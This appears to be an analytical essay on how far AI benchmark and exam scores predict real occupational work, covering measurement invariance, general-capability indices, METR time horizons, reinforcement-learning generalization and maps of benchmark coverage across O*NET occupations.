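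### Measurement invariance

Psychologists have a formal condition for comparing test scores between groups. A test has measurement invariance if people with the same ability have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to:

P(score | ability, group) = P(score | ability)

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers must test for this before they interpret an AI system's score as they would a person's. They illustrate the idea with a simple model of a single test question:

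Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

Here Xᵢ is the score on question i, ξ is the ability the test is supposed to measure, and εᵢ is noise. αᵢ is the expected score of someone with zero ability, so it is higher for easier questions, and λᵢ is how strongly the score depends on ability. If α or λ differs between people and AI models, the same total score can reflect different levels of ability.

Suppose half the marks on a law exam are for recalling rules and half are for applying them, and people usually do about equally well on both halves. A person who scores 75% overall then probably scored about 75% on application. A model could get the same total with 95% on recall and 55% on application. A law firm that needs someone to apply the law would seriously overestimate the model if it treated the two as equals.

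Most direct tests of invariance use personality questionnaires, and models have done badly on them. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes an earlier study in which three language models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite. Their answers also lacked the five-factor structure found in people's answers. Sühr and colleagues point out that a model that gives the same answer to every question can still appear to have an average human personality, because such questionnaires score some items in reverse. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) cautions that a poor fit may come from the testing method and doesn't prove that the model lacks the trait.

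These results carry over only partly to professional exams because exams, unlike personality questionnaires, have right answers. A model that gets most bar exam questions right must at least be able to answer questions of that kind. The dispute is about what else the score implies, and there is less evidence from exams on this, with more mixed results.

One check is whether the same questions are hard for models and people. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reports that models' answers can preserve much of the human order of difficulty, but how much varies widely between tests. On a Brazilian national test with 1,031 questions, ten models' answers made the questions look easier than they were for students. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) finds that models' predictions of which questions students will find hard match each other more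 closely than they match the students' actual results. Larger models are not reliably better at these predictions. Predicting difficulty is a different skill from answering the questions, so the second paper's results are weaker evidence about what an exam measures.

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compares eight models with 42 students on three essay questions from the Thai bar exam, with the models' essays mixed in anonymously. The average totals were close, at 13.1 out of 30 for the models and 12.0 for the students. But the models had the most trouble with a question about partnerships, which required separating the partners' duties to each other from their liability to outsiders and then applying the right rules to the facts. They matched or beat the students on the other two questions, which rewarded more mechanical use of legal rules. Three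 questions are too few to establish a general pattern, but an overall score would hide this kind of difference.

Sühr and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop giving AI human tests and develop new tests for AI. They also present the opposing view that benchmarks don't have to measure a human trait to be useful, since they can often rank models reliably. Even if that view is right, a forecaster still needs more evidence, because the highest-ranked model may not be good enough for a job.

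### What an exam pass still shows

The best reply to the critics is that nobody can do a skilled job without knowing the subject, and an exam is a good test of that. This is easier to see if the forecast is split in two:

P(can do the work) = P(knows the subject) × P(can do the work, given that it knows the subject)

Suppose that passing an exam raises the probability that a candidate knows the subject from 40% to 95%. A person who knows the subject might have an 80% chance of succeeding at the job, because people with that knowledge usually have the other abilities the job requires. Passing then raises the forecast of the person's success from 32% to 76%. An AI system that knows the subject might have only a 20% chance, so passing raises its forecast from 8% to 19%. In this invented example, the same exam result more than doubles both forecasts but leaves the AI system unlikely to succeed.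 Even a perfect score could not raise its forecast above 20% unless the score was also evidence about the other abilities.

In some fields, AI models may still lack the knowledge that an exam tests. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026) reports that an open model with 31 billion parameters scored 51.94% on the US exam for nuclear reactor operators before any special training. The low score may partly reflect the model's size, which was much smaller than that of the leading systems, but the paper also points to a shortage of public text about operating reactors, compared with law and medicine. Passing that exam would therefore be more informative than another pass in law, where almost every leading model now knows the material.

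High exam scores also tend to go with other abilities in AI models, though less dependably than a simple correlation suggests. *LegalScope* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models on 861 questions from legal exams in four countries and 276 tasks based on real Chinese court judgments. Each court task required the model to argue for or against the court's treatment of an issue and choose the relevant law itself. Exam and case scores correlated at 0.817, which seems far stronger than the 0.31 for people.

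But the 28 models varied much more than any employer's applicants. Their exam scores ran from 45.6 for Llama 3.1 8B, a small older model, to 88.0 for GPT-5.5 at a high reasoning setting. Such a wide range strengthens the correlation, which is the reverse of range restriction. Among the 14 models with the highest exam scores, the correlation is only about 0.25, although 14 models are too few for a precise estimate. Forecasters usually care about the leading models, so the lower figure is probably closer to the one they need.

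The case scores are also uncertain, because a language model did most of the grading and its marks for individual answers agreed only weakly with those of two practicing lawyers. The automated grader gave GPT-5.5 at the high setting the best average on the cases, but the lawyers, who marked ten tasks, preferred eight other models to GPT-5.5. When people marked both the exams and the cases, the correlation between the two was still about 0.70, so the overall link doesn't depend on the automated grader.

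Han and colleagues found that the models wrote fluently and cited plausible rules in these cases, but often relied on a rule that was too broad, left out a necessary condition or added facts that were not in the record. These errors were a bigger problem than lack of legal knowledge. A lawyer who made them could lose a real case, even after doing well on the bar exam.

Supporters of exams can also point out that large gains between generations of models have tended to show up on several tests at once. GPT-4's claimed rank on the bar exam was the 90th percentile, up from the 10th for GPT-3.5. Its rank on the LSAT, the US law school admission test, rose by only about 40 percentile points, according to Alexander (2024), in *Why ChatGPT-4’s Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*. The LSAT tests reading and reasoning more than knowledge of the law, so the 40-point gain suggests that the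 model had improved at more than legal recall, though Martínez treats the difference between the two gains as a reason to doubt the bar exam result.

Smaller exam gains are much less reliable predictors of gains on the cases. In Han and colleagues' results, DeepSeek R1 scored 5.7 points higher than DeepSeek V3.2 on the exams but 1.5 points lower on the cases. Grok 4.5 and its predecessor, Grok 4.3, had identical exam scores, but Grok 4.5 scored 10.2 points higher on the cases.

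## How far a result carries from one domain to another

Legal exams and court cases belong to the same field, but forecasters often have to extrapolate from one field to another because many kinds of work have no good benchmark of their own. For example, they might use scores in mathematics and coding to estimate the probability that AI can do bookkeeping. Whether they can do this depends on how strongly models' results in different domains correlate, and on why they correlate.

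### One factor behind many scores

To study how far results carry across domains, researchers start with a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They convert each score to the number of standard deviations it is from that benchmark's average, then correlate every pair of columns. If models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the rest, the correlations are all positive. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman found this pattern in people's test scores and proposed general intelligence as the explanation.

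Researchers then find the weighted sum of the scores that accounts for the most variation between models. Statisticians call this sum the first principal component, and when every benchmark has a positive weight in it, researchers often treat it as a general factor. Factor analysis, a related method, uses only the variation that benchmarks share. To check that a component isn't due to chance, researchers compare its size with that of components calculated in the same way from random numbers.

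Suppose there are K benchmarks and every pair has the same correlation r. The first component's share of the variation is then:

(1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

If ten benchmarks are uncorrelated, the first principal component explains 10% of the variance in their standardized scores. If every pair correlates at 0.5, it explains 55%, so one dimension can account for most of the variance even when no two benchmarks agree very closely.

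In real tables, the share is usually higher than that. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, cites a figure of about 66% for 591 models and a typical range of 40% to 60% for people. He also warns that a general factor only summarizes correlations. It could come from a single ability, from developers training their models on much the same text, or from later models being better at everything.

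### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A table of this kind has many gaps, because few models take every test and old benchmarks become too easy to be worth running. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, deal with the gaps by placing models and benchmarks on a single scale:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. σ is the S-shaped logistic curve, which keeps every predicted score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If its capability is one unit higher than the difficulty, it should score 73% when α_b is 1 and 95% when α_b is 3.

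Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They estimated a capability for each model, and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark, by finding the values that brought the predicted scores closest to the real ones. Two models can then be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, provided other models' scores connect their benchmarks. Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on an arbitrary scale set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

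A single number per model accounts for an average of 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results. It also predicts METR's time horizons better than most individual benchmarks do, accounting for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of a model's time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 benchmarks that had enough data. Forecasters who have to extrapolate from test scores should therefore usually start from an average of many benchmarks rather than from the one that looks most like the job.

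Differences on the index are harder to interpret than rankings. Epoch AI says that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the size of these steps depends on the choice of a logistic curve, and that other curves can fit the data just as well. The essay accepts that a different curve would leave the broad picture much the same. Its larger objection is that people design benchmarks to separate the models of the day, so a trend in the index partly reflects which tests they chose to write. A ten-point lead is therefore good evidence that a model is better, but it doesn't correspond to any fixed amount of extra work that the model can do.

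Some fields have their own index. If a model scores 160 on Epoch AI's mathematics index and 155 overall, its mathematics results are typical of a model that scores 160 overall. A forecaster who judged the model's other abilities by its mathematics would probably overestimate them. A forecaster can also underestimate a highly specialized model, which can have a low overall score and still be very good in its own field.

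### Models released years apart

Epoch AI has also measured how similarly pairs of benchmarks rank models, using rank correlations, which ignore the size of the gaps between scores. The median correlation is 0.73 overall. It is 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, which seems a surprisingly small drop.

But these figures come from models released over several years, and a wide range of models raises correlations, as it did for legal exams and court cases. METR's time horizons, for instance, cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, which almost any test would rank in the same order.

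A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose release date accounts for a share B of the variation on each of two benchmarks, and the variation that remains correlates at w. The overall correlation is then:

r = B + (1 − B) × w

If B is one half, an overall correlation of 0.73 implies that w is only 0.46. Someone choosing between two models released in the same month should rely on 0.46. A forecast of whether next year's models will be better at bookkeeping can make some use of 0.73, which reflects how scores in different domains have risen together, but only if whatever made them rise together also applies to bookkeeping.

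Krakauer looked at models from shorter periods, using four older benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and coding. Among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, the first component accounted for 92% of the variation. Among four models released from September 2024 onward, when developers began training models to reason at length before answering, it accounted for 64%. The drop could mean that models have become more specialized, but four models are too few to establish that, and Krakauer presents the result as provisional.

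### From general scores to economic benchmarks

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) is the most direct test of whether general scores predict economic ones. On July 6, 2026, Zhu saved a copy of the leaderboard run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, and he fixed his hypotheses and thresholds before analyzing it. He kept 12 benchmarks and 421 model configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting. He classed four of the benchmarks as economic: GDPval, which compares AI outputs on professional tasks; Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line; and two tests of agents that serve simulated customers, one of them in banking. The other eight cover science, academic knowledge, scientific coding, long documents and following instructions.

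Only 96 of the 421 configurations had a score on all 12 benchmarks, and the main tests use those 96.

Zhu first tested whether the economic benchmarks form a factor of their own. The first component accounted for 79.4% of the variation. He kept a further factor only if it was larger than 95% of those found in random data of the same shape. The second factor had a size of 0.91, below the threshold of 1.57. He then removed the trend with release date, which accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor, and again only one factor passed. When he extracted three factors anyway, the economic benchmarks grouped together, but the three factors were strongly correlated and the extra two did not meet his rule for keeping them.

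By this test, economic benchmarks mostly measure what other benchmarks measure. Zhu then hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted each model's score on it from the other 11 benchmarks, using a formula fitted to other models. The table shows the typical error, in standard deviations of the hidden benchmark. Always guessing the average would give an error of about 1.

| Basis of the prediction | Typical error | Variation explained |
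|---|---|---|
| Release date and model size | 0.741 | 46% |
| Average of the other benchmarks | 0.474 | 77% |
| Three factors from the other benchmarks | 0.433 | 81% |

Three factors predicted performance on economic tasks better than a plain average did, by a small but statistically clear margin. So the other scores contain some information about economic tasks that an average loses. The advantage appeared only with simple linear formulas. The average did better with two methods that were more flexible but fitted the data worse. Three factors also predicted the eight other benchmarks better, which suggests that the extra information isn't specific to economic tasks.

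The most useful number for a forecaster is the error of roughly half a standard deviation. Suppose a forecaster predicts from the average of a model's other scores that it will score one standard deviation above the average model on an economic benchmark, at about the 84th percentile. If errors follow a normal distribution, the model has about a two in three chance of scoring between the 70th and 93rd percentiles, and a 95% chance of scoring between about the 53rd and 97th.

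That is accurate enough to tell a strong model from a weak one, but much less useful for comparing models of similar ability. If two models' predicted scores differ by 0.3 standard deviations and their errors are independent, the model with the higher prediction will actually score higher only about 67% of the time.

The error is probably larger for an occupation that no benchmark resembles. When Zhu hid one economic benchmark, the other three were still among the predictors. He did not try hiding all four, which would have been a closer test of this case. Zhu also notes that his results describe one leaderboard on one date and that he did not check them against real work. Benchmarks written for particular occupations, such as EconEvals, might reduce the error, but their scores would still only compare a model with other AI models.

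### One deep ability or many separate ones

Zhu's results show how scores have moved together so far. Whether scores will also move together in an untested domain depends on why they have done so, and Epoch AI describes two possible causes in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*.

The "deep" explanation for why scores on seemingly unrelated tasks rise together is that one underlying ability governs how well a model does at all of them. Developers can only raise that ability, which improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" explanation, models have many independent abilities that developers must work on separately. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers have the money to provide them.

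Both explanations predict high correlations between existing benchmarks, so the likelihood ratio for those correlations is close to 1. A forecaster needs other evidence to choose between the explanations.

Some evidence for separate abilities comes from the variation in scores that a general factor doesn't explain. Epoch AI found one large component, which accounted for about half of the variation, and a second that was borderline significant. Models with high values on the second did well on agent tasks and computer use but poorly on vision and very hard mathematics. Epoch AI called this component "Claudiness" because the five models with the highest values were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. The five with the lowest were all from OpenAI. Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern in the errors of their index. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on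 one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark. We would expect this if Anthropic had focused on coding agents and the gains had not fully carried over to other skills. Epoch AI calls the evidence weak. It also comes from models from 2024 and 2025, and a company's priorities can change.

Developers have invested heavily in specialized training data, including practice environments for particular industries. Such data would be less necessary if one ability determined performance in every domain, so this spending also suggests that performance depends on more than one ability. But developers might still buy the data if it improved models in other industries too. AlphaGo, an older example of narrow ability, played go better than any person but could do nothing else.

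The history of language models favors the deep explanation. Early models trained only to predict the next word of ordinary web text beat specialized systems at many language tasks. Newer evidence comes from tests that developers are unlikely to have trained for. Models have improved at a set of Epoch AI puzzles from a game whose name Epoch keeps secret. On MirrorCode, a benchmark in which models rebuild large programs from scratch, they do nearly as well in rare programming languages as in common ones.

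Board and card games provide more cases. Epoch AI tests models on a strategy game that takes an experienced player two to four hours per session. Early models scored well below an expert and hardly improved with practice, but since the release of GPT-6 Astra the best models have, on average, beaten the median human score. Epoch AI also reports that by October 2026 leading models won more than 90% of games at the easiest setting of the card game Slay the Spire and up to 20% at the hardest, when a few months earlier they could barely win. These gains would be surprising if every skill needed its own training. However, the games have clear rules and a definite result, which much paid work lacks.

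Performance could also depend on a handful of broad abilities. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested 83 models on creative tasks in six domains. Models that scored well in one domain tended to score well in the others, even after the researchers adjusted for differences in reasoning ability. A forecaster predicting performance on creative work might therefore learn more from a creative benchmark in a different field than from another reasoning test.

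If the deep explanation is right, the main question about an untested domain is how capable the model is in general. If the contingent one is right, the forecaster should ask whether developers have had a reason to train for the domain, which depends on whether customers will pay for it, whether data is available and whether anyone can easily check the answers.

A forecaster can give some weight to both explanations. Suppose they give the deep explanation a 40% probability, and think a strong model would have a 70% chance of handling some untested kind of work if that explanation is right and a 20% chance if it isn't. Their forecast is then 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 20%, or 40%. If they learn that developers have been buying training data for exactly this work, they might raise the 20% to 60%, which raises the forecast to 64%. These numbers are invented, but they show why news about training data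 can matter as much as another high score.

### Time horizons in different domains

The index ranks models without saying what they can do. METR's time horizons are more concrete, since they give the length of task that a model completes half the time. To estimate one, METR gives a model many tasks of known length and fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

P(success) = σ(β × log₂(h / t))

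Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For METR's original software tasks, β was about 0.6 on average, so each doubling of length divided the odds of success by about 1.8. A model with a two-hour horizon would then complete 77% of half-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks.

The same curve gives a rough idea of reliability. At this slope, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time is about a fifth of its time horizon, and the length it completes 99% of the time is about 1/200. A model with a 40-hour horizon would therefore complete 12-minute tasks about 99% of the time. The 99% estimate extends the curve further than anyone has checked, because measuring a 99% success rate would take many more short tasks than METR has.

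A model with a 50% success rate can still be reliable on some of the tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who found out which tasks GPT-5 always completed could use it for those straight away.

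Most of METR's tasks involve software, so its results may not hold in other domains. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated time horizons from nine existing benchmarks and from data on Tesla's self-driving software.

| Domain | Time horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, contest mathematics and software | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
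| Visual computer use (clicking and typing in ordinary programs) | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla self-driving | Measured by a different method | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful figure, since longer videos are hardly any more difficult | None |

The levels are out of date, but the pattern is still useful. If two domains improve at the same rate, the weaker one trails by a fixed time. At one doubling every four months, a domain whose horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter is about 21 to 27 months behind. If the slower domain improved only as fast as Tesla's software, closing a 50-fold gap would take more than nine years, even if the leading domain stood still. A forecaster therefore needs at least two results from different dates in the domain of interest, because a single score doesn't show the rate of improvement.

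The shorter time horizons in computer use might have had a narrow cause. The OSWorld paper, which introduced one of the computer-use benchmarks, traced 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. A fault like that can lower results across a whole domain, and those results can improve quickly once developers fix it.

METR's sample of domains is probably too favorable, because the tasks that suit a benchmark are also the easiest to train for. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend mostly on skills that none of these benchmarks covers. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

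*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling in task length adds the same difficulty. Among tasks of about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon with much less improvement than it would need to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Part of a fast trend in time horizons may come from models passing through the 2-to-30-minute range.

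ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, looked at errors in the times people take to complete the tasks. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the estimated horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so forecasters can have more confidence in the rate of progress on METR's tasks than in any single horizon estimate.

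*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The tasks are mostly self-contained, with clear instructions and an automatic check. METR compares them to work a new hire could do without knowing the project, and has found that agents do much worse when people judge their work as a whole.

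### Training on tasks that are easy to check

Much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. This method is easiest to apply when a program can check the answer. Perhaps the most important open question about generalization is how far the gains carry over to work that someone has to judge.

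*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 small open models with their versions from before this kind of training. On average, accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points in the domains the developers had trained for and fell by 3.2 points elsewhere. One coding model gained 30 points on coding and lost 23 on everything else.

Those 18 models differed in many ways, so Hu and colleagues also ran an experiment. They trained three copies of one model on 40,000 problems each, one on mathematics, one on code, and one on questions that need broader knowledge. Gains in mathematics carried over to code, and gains in code carried over to mathematics, but neither carried over to law, finance or medicine. Training on the broader questions helped with mathematics and code. A forecaster who applied this directly would give little weight to a new record score in mathematics when predicting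 how well AI will do legal work.

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) report a more hopeful result. They trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 prompts each. They trained one copy on mathematics, using a program to check its answers. They trained another on open-ended conversation, using scores from a reward model, a second AI model trained to predict which answers people prefer.

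| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, checked by a program | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Conversation, scored by a reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics improved conversation 45% to 71% as much as training on conversation did. More mathematics training might not close the gap, since another model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions did no better at conversation. But training on conversation improved mathematics and code almost as much as training on mathematics did.

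The two studies disagree partly because they began from different models. Hu and colleagues chose models that could already follow instructions, whereas Yin and colleagues ran their main experiments on a raw model that could barely hold a conversation, so almost any training might have helped. Another AI model also judged the conversations, and a pleasant answer is not necessarily sound professional advice. Both studies used models far smaller than the leading ones, which are trained on a much wider range of tasks. Epoch AI thinks it possible that the largest systems have passed a threshold beyond which training improves them at everything at once, but says it is unclear how far training generalizes to tasks that are hard to check.

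The best recent evidence on large models is mixed. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements and included tasks that depend on judgment (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of these tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Models of the same generation can finish a week of well-specified software work, but they fell short on these tasks, which would probably take a person much less time.

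Such failures show that the models are not yet good enough, but not whether they are improving. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* illustrates this with one task, reproducing a published experiment on AI debate. The author gave it to 12 models from different generations, with three attempts each, and checked every attempt against 14 requirements. Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed when graded as pass or fail, so the ability seemed to appear suddenly. But the number of requirements met had been rising for years, since GPT-3.5. The early attempts were so poor that the task would have looked impossible to grade at the time.

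This is one task, and the author picked it knowing that later models could do it, so it doesn't show that every hard-to-check skill is improving unseen. But a forecaster who has only a string of failures can ask for the rejected work from several generations of models and have an expert score its parts separately. If the scores are rising, a jump to acceptable work within a generation or two is much more likely than it would seem from the failures alone. If they are flat while mathematics and coding scores climb, the general index is a poor guide to that kind of work, and the forecast should rest mainly on results from the work itself.

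## Matching test questions to the tasks of an occupation

Forecasters need to know how much of a job existing tests cover, whether they trust general scores or prefer specific tests. They can estimate this by listing the job's tasks, marking the ones that tests cover at least partly, and weighting each task by the time it takes.

### How much of a lawyer's job the tests cover

West Virginia University's *Example Career* page reproduces all 22 tasks that O\*NET lists for lawyers. They range from interpreting laws and drafting wills to negotiating settlements, questioning witnesses and supervising legal assistants. VAView's *Lawyers*, another careers page, shows that O\*NET classes 15 as core and seven as supplemental. A task is core if at least 67% of surveyed workers consider it relevant to their job and they rate its importance, on average, at least 3 out of 5. Presenting cases to judges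 and juries is supplemental, presumably because many lawyers never go to trial.

On a generous reading, the bar exam touches on seven of the 22 tasks, or 32%: interpreting laws, studying statutes and decisions, analyzing probable outcomes, judging whether a lawsuit is advisable, developing arguments, drafting documents and writing briefs. But this count gives supervising an assistant the same weight as preparing a case, which may take weeks.

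In *Can Robots Be Lawyers?*, Remus and Levy (2017) used invoices that law firms sent to corporate clients between 2012 and early 2015 to measure how lawyers spend their time. Lawyers label each small block of time on an invoice with a task code, and Remus and Levy grouped the 114 codes into 13 categories. The table combines these categories further and marks what is tested by the bar exam and by the court cases that Han and colleagues gave to 28 models.

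| Work | Hours at firms with over 1,000 lawyers | Hours at smaller firms | Bar exam | Han and colleagues' court cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal analysis and strategy | 28.5% | 27.0% | Analysis only | Analysis only |
| Legal writing, drafting and research | 16.9% | 22.1% | Mostly | Partly |
| Document review, due diligence and document management | 6.5% | 7.7% | No | No |
| Investigating facts | 9.2% | 9.6% | No | No |
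| Advising clients, negotiating and other communication | 21.1% | 13.2% | No | No |
| Court appearances and preparation | 13.9% | 14.5% | No | No |
| Managing the case | 3.7% | 5.6% | No | No |

If all the time spent on analysis and strategy counts as tested, the bar exam covers about 45% of the hours at the largest firms and 49% at the others. If only half of that time counts, the figures fall to 31% and 36%. Adding the court cases barely raises these figures, because they test much the same work. Good results on both tests are stronger evidence about that work than good results on one, but still only indirect evidence about the rest of the job.

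Other benchmarks can extend the coverage a little. *The AI Productivity Index* (Sunstein, Topol and colleagues, 2025) includes 100 unpublished cases modeled on the work of an associate at a large law firm. Document review and due diligence suit this kind of test because they mostly require reading files. Nearly half of the hours would still not be covered, and most of those involve clients, witnesses, opponents or judges.

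The invoices leave out all unbilled time and lawyers who practice alone, who make up about 40% of the profession. Because clients dislike paying for research, firms sometimes bill it under another heading, so the recorded 0.5% for legal research is probably far too low.

The share of a job's hours that AI could handle depends on both the tested and the untested part:

share AI can do = c × s + (1 − c) × u

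Here c is the share of hours that tests cover, s is the share of the tested work that AI does acceptably, and u is the share of the untested work that it does acceptably. Suppose c is 45% and s is known to be 90%. AI can then handle about 41% of the job if it can do none of the untested work, and about 96% if it can do all of it. A better score on the same tests would raise both figures but would not narrow the range between them.

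Few occupations keep records as detailed as lawyers' invoices. In *Estimating time spent on work tasks*, Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) estimated the share of time workers spend on each task in 876 occupations by multiplying how often they do the task by how long it takes. They took the frequencies from O\*NET's surveys. To estimate the durations, they asked GPT-5.2 which task takes longer in every pair of tasks in an occupation, then looked for durations that fit the resulting order and added up to a seven-hour day. In 64% of occupations, they had to drop part of the order to find a solution.

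They checked the order against workers' own rankings in five occupations. For lawyers, the estimated order had a rank correlation of 0.58 with the combined ranking of ten lawyers, while the individual lawyers averaged 0.67. The order is therefore plausible, but they did not check the estimated hours against recorded hours. A forecaster should prefer records like the invoices where they exist.

### Why the untested tasks are different

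Researchers tend to pick tasks that they can describe in a short instruction and grade without much dispute, rather than picking at random, so it isn't safe to assume that AI does the untested tasks about as well as the tested ones. A settlement negotiation, for example, is hard to test because it needs an opponent, and experts may disagree about whether the result was good.

Tasks that are easy to test are also easy to train on, so AI is likely to be better at the tested tasks than at the rest. In the lawyer example, AI can do 90% of the job if u equals s, but only 57% if u is 30%.

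Some tasks go untested for reasons other than being hard, though. Designers have little reason to test work that every leading model already does well, and they may ignore small occupations because fewer customers care about them. A forecaster should therefore ask why a task has no test. If nobody can agree on a good answer, u should be well below s, but if nobody has bothered to write the test, s may be a fair guess for u.

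### Mapping benchmarks to the whole economy

Two recent studies did this matching for the entire US labor market. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) compared 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with O\*NET's 1,016 occupations. Many of the tasks were near copies, so the team sampled from the larger benchmarks until new tasks added little variety, which left 10,288 tasks. GPT-5 then assigned each task to the kinds of work and skills it involved, and its choices agreed with those of human annotators about 90% of the time on a sample of 90.

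The benchmarks concentrate heavily on computer and mathematical work, which Wang and colleagues put at 7.6% of US employment. They estimate that 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital. But only 1.4% of the benchmark examples cover management, and 0.3% cover law, or roughly 60 of 19,179. (That total exceeds the 10,288 tasks because one task can count toward several fields.) The benchmarks also largely omit interaction with other people, which is part of most jobs.

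Wang and colleagues attribute this pattern to convenience. They also report that the benchmarks together cover 56.5% of fields of work, which matches 13 of the 23 job families in their scheme. A field counts as covered if the benchmarks include even one example from it. They warn that a task can be relevant to an occupation without being representative of it, because many benchmarks leave out the context and intermediate steps of the real work.

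Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* (October 2026) uses stricter criteria. Mercor chose 29 benchmarks that resemble real work, require agents to act rather than just answer questions, and are still hard for leading models. It limited the number from each job family so that software would not dominate. A language model matched the test prompts to O\*NET tasks, and a task counted as covered if at least five prompts matched it.

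By this standard, the benchmarks cover 924 of 18,797 tasks, or 4.9%. They cover at least one task in 208 of 923 occupations, including 29 of 36 in computing and mathematics but only 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners. Mercor combined the map with Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' time estimates and concluded that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

Law accounts for 0.3% of the examples in Wang and colleagues' sample, but Mercor counts five of seven legal occupations as covered. Both can be true, because Mercor requires only five prompts per task, so a few dozen are enough to cover several tasks. Mercor's list also includes its own benchmarks of professional work. Five prompts are very few for judging reliability, since a model that succeeds on 55% of such prompts would still pass all five about 5% of the time.

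Mercor has a commercial interest in these gaps because it sells custom evaluations and training data, which its *APEX newsletter* advertises. It calls the results provisional and acknowledges that any incomplete list of benchmarks makes coverage look lower than it is. Leaving out benchmarks that models have mastered has a similar effect. The 90% figure is therefore probably too high, although Wang and colleagues, academics who used a longer list, also found large gaps.

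Mercor's map supports the idea that some gaps in benchmark coverage reflect the size of the market more than the difficulty of the work. Benchmarks were more likely to cover tasks in occupations with a large total wage bill, and tasks that earlier research had rated as suitable for AI. They cover lawyers' AI-suitable tasks heavily but barely cover those of legal secretaries and court clerks, whose work earlier research rated about as suitable.

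### Writing tests for every kind of work

One way to fill these gaps is to have AI write the missing tests. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) introduces EconEvals, a set of benchmarks built around O\*NET's 2,087 work activities, which group similar tasks from different occupations. The researchers first looked for real work questions in 4.5 million public chatbot conversations, using a search program to find conversations that resembled each task and language models to remove poor matches. This produced at least 50 questions for each of 143 activities, or 6.9% of the total.

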